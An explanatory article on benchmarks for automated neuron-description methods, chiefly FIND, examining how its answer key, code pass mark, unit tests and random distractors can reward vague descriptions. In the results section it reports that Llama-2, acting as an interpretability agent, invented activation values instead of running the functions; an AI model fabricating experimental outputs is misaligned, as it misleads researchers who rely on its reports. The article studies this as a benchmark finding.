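# Benchmarks for the accuracy of automated neuron descriptions

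## What neuron labellers do, and why their labels are hard to check

Benchmarks for neuron descriptions measure how accurately automated methods describe what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, a neuron produces a number, its activation. A high activation means the input contains something the neuron responds to. In image networks, a neuron is often one channel of a convolutional layer. It computes a value at every position of a grid laid over the image, and the average of these values is its activation.

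*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a neuron in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby. "Grass near animals" is a description of that neuron (papers also use "label" and "explanation"). A patient person can work out such a description by hand, but networks contain thousands of neurons, so researchers have built automated methods, called labellers, to produce the descriptions. Most labellers start from exemplars, which are inputs shown with the neuron's activations on them, usually the few inputs that activate it most.

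Hernandez and colleagues used their neuron descriptions to find neurons sensitive to human faces, even though faces in the training images had been obscured. They also made a classifier more robust by deleting neurons that responded to misleading text in the pictures. In either case, a wrong description would have led them to the wrong neuron.

### How the labellers work

Nearly every labeller scores a set of candidate descriptions and chooses the one with the highest score. A benchmark that scores descriptions in much the same way as a particular labeller will therefore favour that labeller.

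Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built *Network Dissection*, the oldest of the labellers here, around a dataset they assembled called Broden, in which most labels for objects, parts, materials and colours apply to individual pixels. Their program marks the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions that carry each label. The score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. The concept with the highest score becomes the description if its score exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold that requires the regions to share only about one pixel in 25 of their combined area. Descriptions are also limited to Broden's labels, each of which is a single English word. The best available description of the grass neuron would therefore be something like "grass", and a neuron whose concept is missing from Broden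 scores badly however clear its behaviour.

MILAN, the labeller of Hernandez and colleagues, produces free text. They showed crowdworkers the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people did this for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. A captioning model trained on the resulting 60,000 annotations then describes new neurons from their own top 15 images. It looks for the description d that maximises

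log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of exemplars, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those exemplars with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The subtracted term, with λ set to 0.2, penalises stock phrases. MILAN therefore optimises for the caption a person would write under 15 pictures, and the neuron's activation on all other images plays no part. On unfamiliar material it can go badly astray: it described one neuron's brass instruments as noodle dishes.

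*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without annotation. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well any image matches any piece of text. CLIP-Dissect scores 20,000 common English words against every image in a large collection, then returns the word whose scores best fit the neuron's activations. The measure of fit, SoftWPMI, is a graded version of MILAN's formula. In practice it gives nearly equal weight to the 100 most activating images and none to the rest. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a standard network in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN.

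*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which needs images with class labels but no pixel-level regions. INVERT searches for the labelled concept, or combination of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, that the neuron separates best from everything else. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. Maximising the AUC favours narrow labels. For one neuron in ResNet18, a small image classifier, INVERT returned "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 1%, INVERT returned a much broader formula about public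 transport and motor vehicles, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

FALCON (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*) also uses CLIP, but adds counterexamples. It crops the top images to the region that excites the neuron, retrieves the closest captions for each crop from a huge caption collection, and ranks the words in those captions by their average CLIP match. It then finds images that the rest of the network represents much like the top images but that barely activate this neuron, and removes any word that also fits those counterexamples. For one neuron, the candidate words included "white", "dog", "shaggy", "corded" and "komondor" (a breed with a corded coat). FALCON removed "white" and "dog" because they also fitted the counterexamples. It tries to label only selected neurons. Kalibhat and colleagues found that individual neurons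 could explain less than 20% of the representations they studied.

Describe-and-Dissect, presented in Bai, Iyer and colleagues' *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), uses a neuron's response to generated images to help choose its description. One model captions the images that activate the neuron most, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures of each candidate. The method selects the candidate whose pictures rank highest in the neuron's activations, weighted by how closely they resemble the captioned images.

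*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses that last step as its whole method. A language model proposes a concept based on earlier scores, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's mean activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to generalise from the best three concepts, the concept with the highest score becomes the label. This score is very close to what the *CoSy* benchmark (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) measures, and both use Stable Diffusion XL to generate the images. A high CoSy score for LINE therefore partly shows that LINE's search worked.

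Interpretability agents are labellers built on a language model that chooses its own test inputs and revises its description as results come in. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that worked on text and numbers. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images with MAIA, in which the vision-language model GPT-4V writes short Python programs to run experiments. The programs can fetch the 15 most activating images from a standard dataset, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on each image. To test the grass neuron, an agent could edit the cow out of a picture of a pasture and check whether the activation drops.

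An agent of this kind does not maximise a formula. The prompt for a MAIA agent in *AnyBottle* (2026) instructs the model to update its hypotheses after each result and to stop when it is confident or after 25 rounds. The language model therefore determines how much evidence is enough. As a partial safeguard, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes images without knowing the earlier hypotheses, but they report that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

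### Why hidden neurons have no answer key

Training adjusts a network until its final output is right. It doesn't assign meanings to the hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, and no record exists of what each one is for. There is therefore no authoritative answer against which to check a labeller's description. As Kopf and colleagues point out, each group of developers devised its own test instead. Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether FALCON's words were relevant to a neuron's images. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's wording with human annotations, which are themselves unreliable.

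Both tests rely on the most activating images, which are weak evidence about the rest of a neuron's behaviour. Suppose the top 15 images for the grass neuron all show cattle on pasture. The descriptions "grass", "cattle", "countryside" and "grass near animals" would all fit. Telling them apart would require other images, such as an empty lawn or a cow in a barn, but these are not in the top 15. A person who rates a description against the same 15 images the labeller saw is checking how well it captions those images, and learns little about the neuron.

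The sample is also tiny and skewed. Fifteen images are 0.03% of the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 photographs, and they all come from the extreme upper end of the neuron's activation range. Oikarinen and Weng warn that some neurons may do different things at different levels of activation. Even the top images can show unrelated things. Kalibhat and colleagues show a neuron whose top images include both mushrooms and water towers.

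Including weaker activations gives a labeller more evidence but does not make labelling easy. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which a language model receives captions of image patches, each with an activation between 0 and 10. For one unit, a close-up of a grassy field has an activation of 5 and a patch of cloudy blue sky has 6, so the label "grass" or "sky" would describe only one of the two patches.

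A limited vocabulary can also hide an error, because a better label may be missing from the candidates. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a neuron whose best label from a fixed list was "pool table", but their search found that it activated more strongly on weightlifting.

The correct descriptions are known for the neurons in an image classifier's output layer. Each is trained to respond to one class, so the correct description of the sea lion neuron is "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. When they supplied the class names as the word list, it picked the right name for 95% of the neurons.

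When Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 common words as the list instead, they scored each description by how similar its meaning was to the class name, with identical phrases scoring 1. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, against 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.97 when its list was the class names, so much of its success depended on having the right answer among the candidates. Oikarinen and Weng had also chosen SoftWPMI over three other measures of fit based on its results on these same output neurons, which gives their method some advantage in this comparison.

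Bykov and colleagues ran a similar comparison, in which INVERT identified the correct class for 73.2% of ResNet18's output neurons and Network Dissection did so for 19.2%. Both methods scored 95% or higher on two image-segmentation networks, so the large gap on ResNet18 seems to be due as much to the kind of network as to the labellers.

Output neurons are poor substitutes for hidden ones. Training pushes each output neuron towards a single class that already has a name, whereas the grass neuron responds to a combination that no class list contains. A labeller could do well on "sea lion" and still leave the animals out of its description of the grass neuron.

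Researchers have found two ways to test descriptions without knowing the neurons' correct labels. One, used by CoSy, is to generate images from a description and check whether they activate the real neuron more than ordinary images do, as they should if the description is right. This works for any hidden neuron, but it depends on the image generator correctly depicting what the description means.

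The other way is to write a function that behaves like a neuron with a chosen meaning, and then see whether a labeller recovers that meaning. The correct label is then certain, but the artificial neuron may not behave enough like a real one. An early example, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023), has only 19 "neuron puzzles", which are invented neurons with known explanations. With so few, a single puzzle shifts a labeller's success rate by more than five percentage points, so only a large difference between two labellers would show. FIND, from the same year, contains more than 2,000 functions.

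## FIND: functions with known answers, and how descriptions of them are marked

FIND, a benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, contains 2,275 functions, each a short Python script. A labeller can run the script on any input and see the output, but it can't see the code. After trying enough inputs, it describes the function in words, code or both.

Only 200 of the functions resemble neurons in the strict sense, in that they take a word and return a number that is higher when the word fits some concept. The others test skills, such as working out a formula or noticing an exception to a rule, that a labeller might need when examining larger parts of a network.

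| Kind of function | Number | Example | What receives a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x → ax + b | code |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | code and description |
| Single concept | 140 | high for words about winter sports | description |
| Either-or concept | 60 | high for winter sports or for plants and botany | description |
| Factual relation | 75 | country → capital city | description |

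### Numbers, strings and facts

A numeric function starts as a familiar formula, such as a straight line, a sine wave or a square root. Schwettmann and colleagues scaled each formula by a random factor and shifted it by a random constant, both between −30 and 30. They then made some of the functions harder. They added random noise to the output of 15% of the functions. Compositions, which add or multiply two simple formulas, make up 15%. In 15%, a small neural network trained to imitate the formula replaces it, so the labeller works with an imperfect copy. In 15%, part of the input range is corrupted, and the function returns values close to its overall average there. Some of these corrupted stretches are only 5 to 20 units long, while others extend infinitely in one direction.

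The correct answer for an imitation network is ambiguous. The networks were trained on inputs from −100 to 100, but descriptions of them are marked on inputs from −128 to 128, so more than a fifth of the marked range lies outside the training range. Networks of this type tend to continue in straight lines there, so an imitated sine wave stops being a wave. A labeller could reasonably describe either the sine wave or the network's actual output.

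String functions manipulate text. About 30% perform one operation, such as reversing a word, and 70% chain operations together. One of the chained functions replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, which turns "apple" into "flppa".

The 25 factual relations, including opera to composer, gemstone to colour and river to length, come from Wikidata, a public database. Each has an intact version and two corrupted versions. For example, one corrupted version of country to capital returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and the other does so for countries in South America. The intact version also returns "undefined" when the input isn't a country. A labeller that gets "undefined" for Peru would get the same output for "banana", so it has to try other South American countries to find the pattern.

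MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* presents FIND as a test bed of functions that resemble computations inside trained networks, mostly in their complications. Real neurons can respond to two unrelated concepts, as the either-or functions do, and skewed training data could leave a real network with a blind spot like the one for South America. But Schwettmann and colleagues regard FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for labelling real networks, so a labeller that does well on FIND's clean functions may still do badly on the messier ones in a real network.

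### Making a neuron for a concept

No one can write down a formula for how closely a word relates to road transport. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, to do the work inside each concept neuron. For every word the labeller tries, the script asks Vicuna to reply 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The script then ignores the reply and reads the scores, or logits, that Vicuna gave to the two possible replies. The neuron's activation is

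s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where pᵢ = exp(logitᵢ).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p₁ gives s = 1 / (1 + exp(logit₀ − logit₁)), so the activation depends only on the difference between Vicuna's logits for the two replies. An activation of 0.5 means that Vicuna gives the two replies equal probability. The activation measures confidence in a yes-or-no answer rather than degree of relatedness. Two words that clearly qualify will both have activations near 1, even if one is a far more typical example. Activations in real networks often have no upper limit, and a real neuron can respond three times as strongly to one suitable input as to another.

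An either-or neuron uses nearly the same prompt. It names two concepts and asks for a 1 if the word relates to either.

Schwettmann and colleagues print a full session in which an interpretability agent running on GPT-4 investigates the road transport neuron. The agent begins with ordinary words such as "cat", "tree", "car" and "house", notices that only "car" gets a response, and goes on to other vehicles. These are some of the activations it saw:

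| car | bus | motorcycle | scooter | bicycle | train | airplane | helicopter | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

The agent concluded that the neuron is selective for "ground transportation vehicles". This is close, but it wrongly includes trains. The train barely activates the neuron, although its activation is still more than a hundred times the helicopter's. The official answer, "road transport", is also imperfect because it includes bicycles, for which Vicuna's output slightly favoured "no". "Motor vehicles that use roads" fits these numbers better than either description.

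The answer key records the concept that Schwettmann and colleagues put in the prompt, but a labeller can observe only how Vicuna applies that concept. Where Vicuna departs from ordinary usage, a perfect description of the neuron's behaviour would not match the key. How often this happens depends on how faithfully Vicuna follows the prompt.

### Checking the answer key

Schwettmann and colleagues asked human annotators for ten words related to each of the 140 single concepts. The words for climate included "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere". They then ran the neurons on those words and on ten words drawn at random from the lists for other concepts. The mean activation was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones.

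For many concepts the separation is almost perfect. The winter sports neuron averages 0.98 on its own words and 0.002 on others. But the appendix, which lists every concept, shows five neurons that average below 0.5 on the words people chose for them: hiking (0.38), proteins (0.40), utilization and ownership (0.40), ratios and proportions (0.45) and lighthouses (0.49). A labeller could test the hiking neuron on "trail" or "backpack", get a weak response and reasonably go on to test other concepts.

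Other neurons respond too strongly to unrelated words. The linguistics and art neurons both average 0.46 on such words. Vicuna may have reasonably judged that any word has something to do with linguistics. The worst case is the neuron named "the relationship of an element to its class", which averages 0.89 on its own words and 0.71 on random ones. A labeller seems unlikely to recover that name from the outputs, and arguably shouldn't be expected to.

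An average also doesn't show how much activations vary within a concept. Road transport has a mean of 0.79 on its related words, but the session with the agent suggests that activations are near 1 for some vehicles and much lower for others that a person would also count as road transport.

On the factual relations, Vicuna gave the correct answer for 91.2% of inputs. A model of this size could easily get some of these relations wrong, such as the height of a country's tallest skyscraper or of its average inhabitant. The labeller has to look for exceptions in these functions, but when it finds a wrong answer, it can't tell whether the answer is a deliberate corruption or a mistake by Vicuna. The string functions and most of the numeric ones don't have this problem because they run as ordinary code.

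Even with these flaws, the key compares well with the alternative, which is to use researchers' published descriptions of parts of real networks. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They took six published analyses of circuits, groups of components in a language model that together perform a task, and checked whether an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 reached the same conclusions. Some of the published conclusions turned out to be doubtful. One study had described an attention head, a component that passes information between words, as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them. So when the agent disagrees with a published answer, either could be wrong.

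They also found that Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the position and role of each head. For another, it could guess something close to the published account. To test how much the agent relied on memory for the circuit it had memorised, they mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Accuracy dropped substantially only once the scrambled share passed 70%, so the agent did depend on the evidence, though surprisingly little of the data had to be clean.

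FIND largely avoids the first problem, since a concept neuron's name is at least the cause of its behaviour. It is less protected against memorization and guessing. The functions and their descriptions have been public since 2023, so newer language models may have been trained on them. Anyone can generate new numeric and string functions with FIND's code, but new concepts take more work because people must supply a list of related words for each one. Most of the existing 140 concepts could also be the names of encyclopedia categories, which makes them easier for a labeller to guess.

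### Marking code

For numeric functions, the labeller writes Python code that should reproduce the function. If f is the true function and g is the labeller's version, the code counts as correct when

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1,

where E means the average over x from −128 to 128. The top of the fraction is the average squared error. Dividing by the average square of f puts large and small functions on the same scale.

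This pass mark is generous. In a session that Schwettmann and colleagues print beside the road transport one, the true function stays at 9.7, drops steeply near x = 6 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 measured the drop correctly, getting 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7, but then wrote code that puts the drop between −6 and 0. The code's error works out at about 0.04, less than half the limit, because the two functions differ only on a small part of a very wide range.

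Functions with a large constant offset are even easier, because the offset increases the denominator. For a sine wave with amplitude a around a constant b, a labeller that answered "always b" would have an error of (a²/2) / (a²/2 + b²), which is below 0.1 whenever b is more than about 2.1 times a. If a and b are equally likely to fall anywhere in FIND's range, the error is below 0.1 for nearly a quarter of the waves.

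Short corrupted stretches hardly affect the mark either. For f(x) = |x|, ignoring a corrupted stretch of 20 units worsens the mark by at most about 0.05. The labeller is told to report any such interval, but code that leaves it out can still pass.

For string functions, the labeller's code must give exactly the same output as the true function, which Schwettmann and colleagues check on ten test strings. If the true function reverses a word and changes one letter, code that only reverses the word gets no credit. This standard is much stricter than the numeric one, so a difference between a labeller's numeric and string scores is weak evidence of which kind of function it understands better.

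### Marking descriptions in words

Descriptions in words are harder to mark, because many different wordings can be right. FIND marks them with what Schwettmann and colleagues call unit tests. A judge, itself a language model, reads the labeller's description and three examples, and has to pick the example that comes from the function being described. The other two, the distractors, come from other functions of the same type. If the description is "gives the capital of a country", the examples might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. Each function gets ten tests, and the score is the share that the judge gets right.

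A judge that guesses will be right a third of the time, so a description that gives it no useful information will score about 0.33. Suppose that a description determines the answer to some tests and leaves the judge guessing on the rest. A score of s then means that it determined the answer to a fraction (3s − 1)/2 of all the tests. For example, a score of 0.8 corresponds to 70%.

Ten tests are also too few to support strong conclusions about any single function. In their printed examples, Schwettmann and colleagues show unit-test scores in green when they are above chance. An uninformative description would get four or more of the ten tests right about 44% of the time, so its score would often appear in green. Averages over 140 or 1,000 functions vary much less.

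For concept neurons, the judge receives words without their activations. Its three examples might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU", and it picks the one that fits the description. The activations of 0.41 for the bicycle and 0.13 for the train therefore don't affect the marks. This makes the marks less sensitive to quirks in how Vicuna interprets a concept such as road transport, but a labeller gets no credit for noticing that a neuron responds to some road vehicles much more than others.

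#### The judge

Schwettmann and colleagues considered GPT-4 as the judge but decided against it because every user of the benchmark would have to pay for it, and OpenAI retires old versions, after which no one could reproduce earlier scores. They fine-tuned Vicuna-13B instead. To compare judges, they gave each one the correct description of every function, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

| Judge | Strings | Concepts | Relations |
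|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B after fine-tuning | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| Vicuna-13B before fine-tuning | 34.5% | 39.0% | 40.0% |

Fine-tuning raised Vicuna from little better than guessing to a higher score than GPT-4 on all three types. But Vicuna, unlike GPT-4, was trained on 30,000 practice tests made from FIND's own string functions, concepts and relations, with descriptions that GPT-4 wrote after reading the code. With the tests spread evenly over the three types, there were roughly 10 per string function, 50 per concept neuron and 130 per relation. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rises in the same order. Some of its lead over GPT-4 probably comes from familiarity with these particular functions, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on new ones.

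The more useful comparison is between the judge and people, on descriptions that a labeller wrote. Schwettmann and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to do the same unit tests as the judge on GPT-4's descriptions of 25 concept neurons and 25 relations, with three workers per test. On the concept neurons, the workers gave the descriptions an average score of 0.71 and the judge gave them 0.66. On the relations, the workers' average was 0.70 and the judge's was 0.72. The judge and the workers also largely agreed on which functions GPT-4 had described well, with rank correlations of 0.904 for concepts and 0.89 for relations, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

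These high correlations make it unlikely that the judge distorts the scores much for concepts and relations. The scores for string functions are less certain, because the judge is weakest on them and Schwettmann and colleagues didn't ask people to mark them, as the task may need special expertise. The agreement is also limited, however many workers take part, because people and the judge chose among the same three examples. If those examples can't be used to tell a good description from a vague one, both will pass the vague one and still agree.

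### What random distractors let through

Schwettmann and colleagues say that unit tests can separate "transportation" from "road transportation". A test that set "motorway" against "runway" could do this, because only the narrower description gives a clear answer. But FIND draws its distractors at random. Among its 140 concepts, the five closest to road transport are transport, air transport, rail transport, aircraft and airports. If the two distractors come from two of the other 139 concepts, only about 7% of tests will include a word from any of these five. In the other 93%, the distractors come from topics such as chess or Buddhism, and "transportation" picks out the correct word just as well as "road transportation". Even if the judge has to guess whenever a word from a related concept appears, the vaguer description scores only about four percentage points lower.

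It is even easier for a vague description to score well on the relations. Eight of the 25 take a country as input and return its capital, its official language, the colour of its flag and so on. A description that says only "gives some fact about a country" doesn't identify the rule, but about half the time neither distractor will involve a country, and the judge can pick the genuine example from its input alone. If the judge guesses among the examples that involve countries in the remaining tests, the description will score a little over 0.7.

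GPT-4's code exactly reproduced only 23% of the string functions, while its descriptions of the same functions scored 0.82 in unit tests. Some of that gap is reasonable, because a person can describe a function correctly and still make a mistake in the code. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the gap to unit tests penalizing vague descriptions and small errors less.

They report that descriptions of corrupted relations surprisingly scored slightly higher than descriptions of intact ones, although the labeller almost always missed the corruption and described both versions in much the same way. Two of the ten tests for a corrupted relation come from the corrupted part, so a description that leaves out the exception should lose marks on those tests. Random distractors probably explain why it doesn't. Suppose the description is "gives the capital of a country" and the examples are Peru → undefined,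 ruby → red and an opera with its composer. Peru → undefined contradicts the description, but it is the only example with a country, so a sensible judge will pick it anyway.

Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more examples from the corrupted part to test whether labellers find it. If the explanation above is right, that won't help much, because the extra tests will be just as easy to pass. Better distractors would help. If the options included both Peru → undefined and Peru → Lima, a judge whose description omits the exception would choose Lima and get the test wrong.

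One advantage of random distractors is that they are hard to exploit. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined scoring data on Neuronpedia, a public site that holds descriptions of units in language models. A language model is given a description and a snippet of text with some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The genuine snippets were nearly always cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that were given the description. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. The rule still reached 0.880 when the marks on the false snippets were placed at random instead.

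Chen also proves that if some feature is equally common among genuine and false examples, a rule that uses only that feature scores exactly at chance. FIND nearly meets this condition, because every distractor is a genuine example of some other function. Averaged over the benchmark, a judge that ignored the description should get a third of the tests right. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often made up a function's outputs instead of running the script when it was the labeller. Consistent with chance performance, its smaller version scored 0.33 on strings and 0.34 on concepts. A vague guess about countries or cities could account for that version's higher score of 0.46 on relations.

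Harder distractors would have to be chosen carefully to keep this property. If "undefined" appeared only in genuine examples, a judge could learn to pick it every time. Using Peru → undefined as a distractor for the intact relation would prevent this. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best one achievable without the description, and checking that shuffling the descriptions among the functions lowers the score. Both checks would take little work on FIND.

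### Why not grade the description directly?

Schwettmann and colleagues chose unit tests after finding GPT-4 too lenient when it compared the labeller's description directly with the true one. GPT-4 judged that "selective for inputs related to road transportation" and "selective for inputs related to transportation" describe the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same rule with an exception for South America. FIND's complications are meant to test whether descriptions capture such differences.

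The calculations above suggest that unit tests with random distractors are barely stricter about road transport, and in practice they didn't penalise the missing exception either. Their advantage is that choosing better examples can fix them without changing the judge. With direct grading, strictness depends on the grading model and on how its instructions define agreement.

Other researchers have accepted direct grading. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave language models black boxes to work out, much as FIND does. These included short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, and formal languages, which are rules for which strings of symbols are allowed. GPT-4o compared each model's description with the true one and marked it from 0 to 10, using criteria written for each type of black box. The researchers preferred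 this to checking whether the description predicts the right outputs, because scientists have to communicate what they find in words.

Marking descriptions out of ten also made it easy to find the worst ones and study why they failed. Geng and colleagues had people read 20 failed descriptions of programs, each marked below 2. In 17 of them, the model had invented a rule far more complicated than the true one. A unit-test score is less useful for this, since a description could score low because it is too complicated, too vague or about the wrong thing.

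Direct grading suits these black boxes better than FIND's concept neurons. A rule such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs" exactly defines its formal language, so any description that departs from it is wrong. The label "road transport" only approximates what its neuron does. A strict grader would mark down "motor vehicles that use roads" for differing from that label, even though this description fits the neuron's activations better.

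## What labellers scored on artificial functions and neurons

Schwettmann and colleagues tested four language models on FIND in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the 70-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. Each worked as an interpretability agent, choosing its own inputs. In the table, the code columns give the share of functions for which the agent's code passed. The last column gives the average unit-test score, where guessing scores 0.33.

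| Agent's language model | Numeric functions: code | String functions: code | String functions: description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% | 23% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 13% | 0.66 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.33 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

GPT-4 did best in every column, but its code passed for only a third of the numeric functions, even with FIND's lenient pass mark.

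Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on how the descriptions are marked. GPT-4's code failed on about 670 numeric functions and 770 string functions, together 63% of the benchmark. The failure rate can be as low as 48% only if some string functions count as solved because of a description in words, or if the smaller categories carry extra weight.

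Llama-2 scored at chance largely because it tended to invent outputs. While investigating the journalism neuron, for example, the smaller version made up activations of 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded that the neuron responds to physical objects. The neuron actually averages 0.02 on words unrelated to journalism.

Schwettmann and colleagues tried several system prompts to get Llama-2 to do the task, but it still averaged only 1.4 exchanges with each function, compared with 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for GPT-4. Its scores are therefore a poor measure of how well it can describe the evidence it has.

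### What ten exemplars were worth

For concept neurons and factual relations, Schwettmann and colleagues also tried supplying exemplars. In one setting, the language model had to write its description from ten fixed inputs and the function's outputs on them. In another, it started with those ten and could then run its own experiments. These are the unit-test scores:

| Language model | Concepts: own inputs | Concepts: exemplars only | Concepts: both | Relations: own inputs | Relations: exemplars only | Relations: both |
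|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The original table labels the exemplars-only columns "MILAN", which is misleading because the experiment doesn't use MILAN, an image-captioning model. The labeller in those columns is GPT-4, or whichever language model the row names, working from ten words. It resembles MILAN only in that it can't choose its own inputs.

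The ten words also give the labeller a strong hint, because two come from the list that people wrote for the right concept and the other eight come from lists for other concepts. For the climate neuron, the two could be "humidity" and "temperature". A labeller that sees high activations for those two words and near-zero activations for the rest hardly needs to investigate further.

For concept neurons, providing exemplars mattered more than the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The larger Llama-2 scored 0.61 with exemplars, higher than GPT-4 without them (0.56). Assuming that a description either settles a unit test or leaves the judge guessing, GPT-4's descriptions settled about 34% of the tests when it chose its own inputs and about 84% when it had exemplars.

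In the exemplars-only setting, someone who knew the answer had already found relevant inputs for the labeller, so the results don't show that labellers do better without experiments. An agent that starts without exemplars is also in an unusual position, because researchers who label real neurons can normally search a dataset for inputs that activate them. Such a search would find "humidity" only if the dataset contained it, whereas FIND's exemplars always include two relevant words.

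Once GPT-4 had the exemplars, further experiments did not raise its score on concepts, although there was some room for improvement, since the judge scores 0.98 when given the correct descriptions. Further experiments would mostly refine a description, for example by showing whether a road transport neuron also responds to trains, and such refinements add almost nothing to the score on unit tests with random distractors.

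Experiments raised GPT-4's score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92. Two examples of a relation fit more possible explanations than two examples of a concept. If a function maps two countries to two numbers, for example, the numbers could be heights of mountains, skyscrapers or people, and trying more countries would help to identify which.

GPT-4 also did much better on relations than on concepts when it chose its own inputs, probably in part because of the instructions. For relations, they suggest trying places, events and people, and 19 of the 25 relations take a place or a person as input. For concepts, they only recommend a diverse selection of words. GPT-3.5 scored close to chance on relations with the same advice, so the advice wasn't enough by itself.

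The small differences in the table are not reliable. Schwettmann and colleagues give no margins of error, and the relations columns cover only 75 functions. GPT-4's 0.78 and 0.74 on relations are too close to rank, but the rise to 0.92 is probably real.

### Why agents missed rare concepts and corrupted regions

Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the agents' low scores on concepts to narrow search. The agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a neuron for the New York Times or for arachnids.

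GPT-4 was lucky with the road transport neuron, because "car" was among the first six of the 25 words it tried. If an agent drew 25 words at random from the lists that people wrote for all 140 concepts, the chance that at least one came from the right list would be about one in six. Some concepts overlap, so the chance of getting a response from the neuron would be somewhat higher.

Testing inputs close to the right concept often doesn't help an agent find it either. "Airplane" activated the road transport neuron about as weakly as "dog" did, at roughly 0.001, so an agent that had tried only aircraft and animals would have had no reason to think that aircraft were closer.

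Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that too little sampling also explains why agents almost never found the corrupted regions. In the session they print for a numeric function, GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, but nothing between 50 and 100 or between −100 and −50. That function had no corrupted region, but on functions with a short one, the same inputs would miss it entirely more than a third of the time.

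GPT-4 stopped after about four exchanges on average, even though running a function takes little compute and the instructions encouraged many tests. Its failures therefore came partly from stopping too early.

### Artificial neurons for images

To test their agent, MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues built artificial neurons that take images as input, whereas FIND's concept neurons take words. The neurons' main component is Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase. Given an image and the word "stripes", it draws boxes around the regions that match and scores each match. A second model, SAM, then outlines whatever is in the boxes whose scores meet a set threshold.

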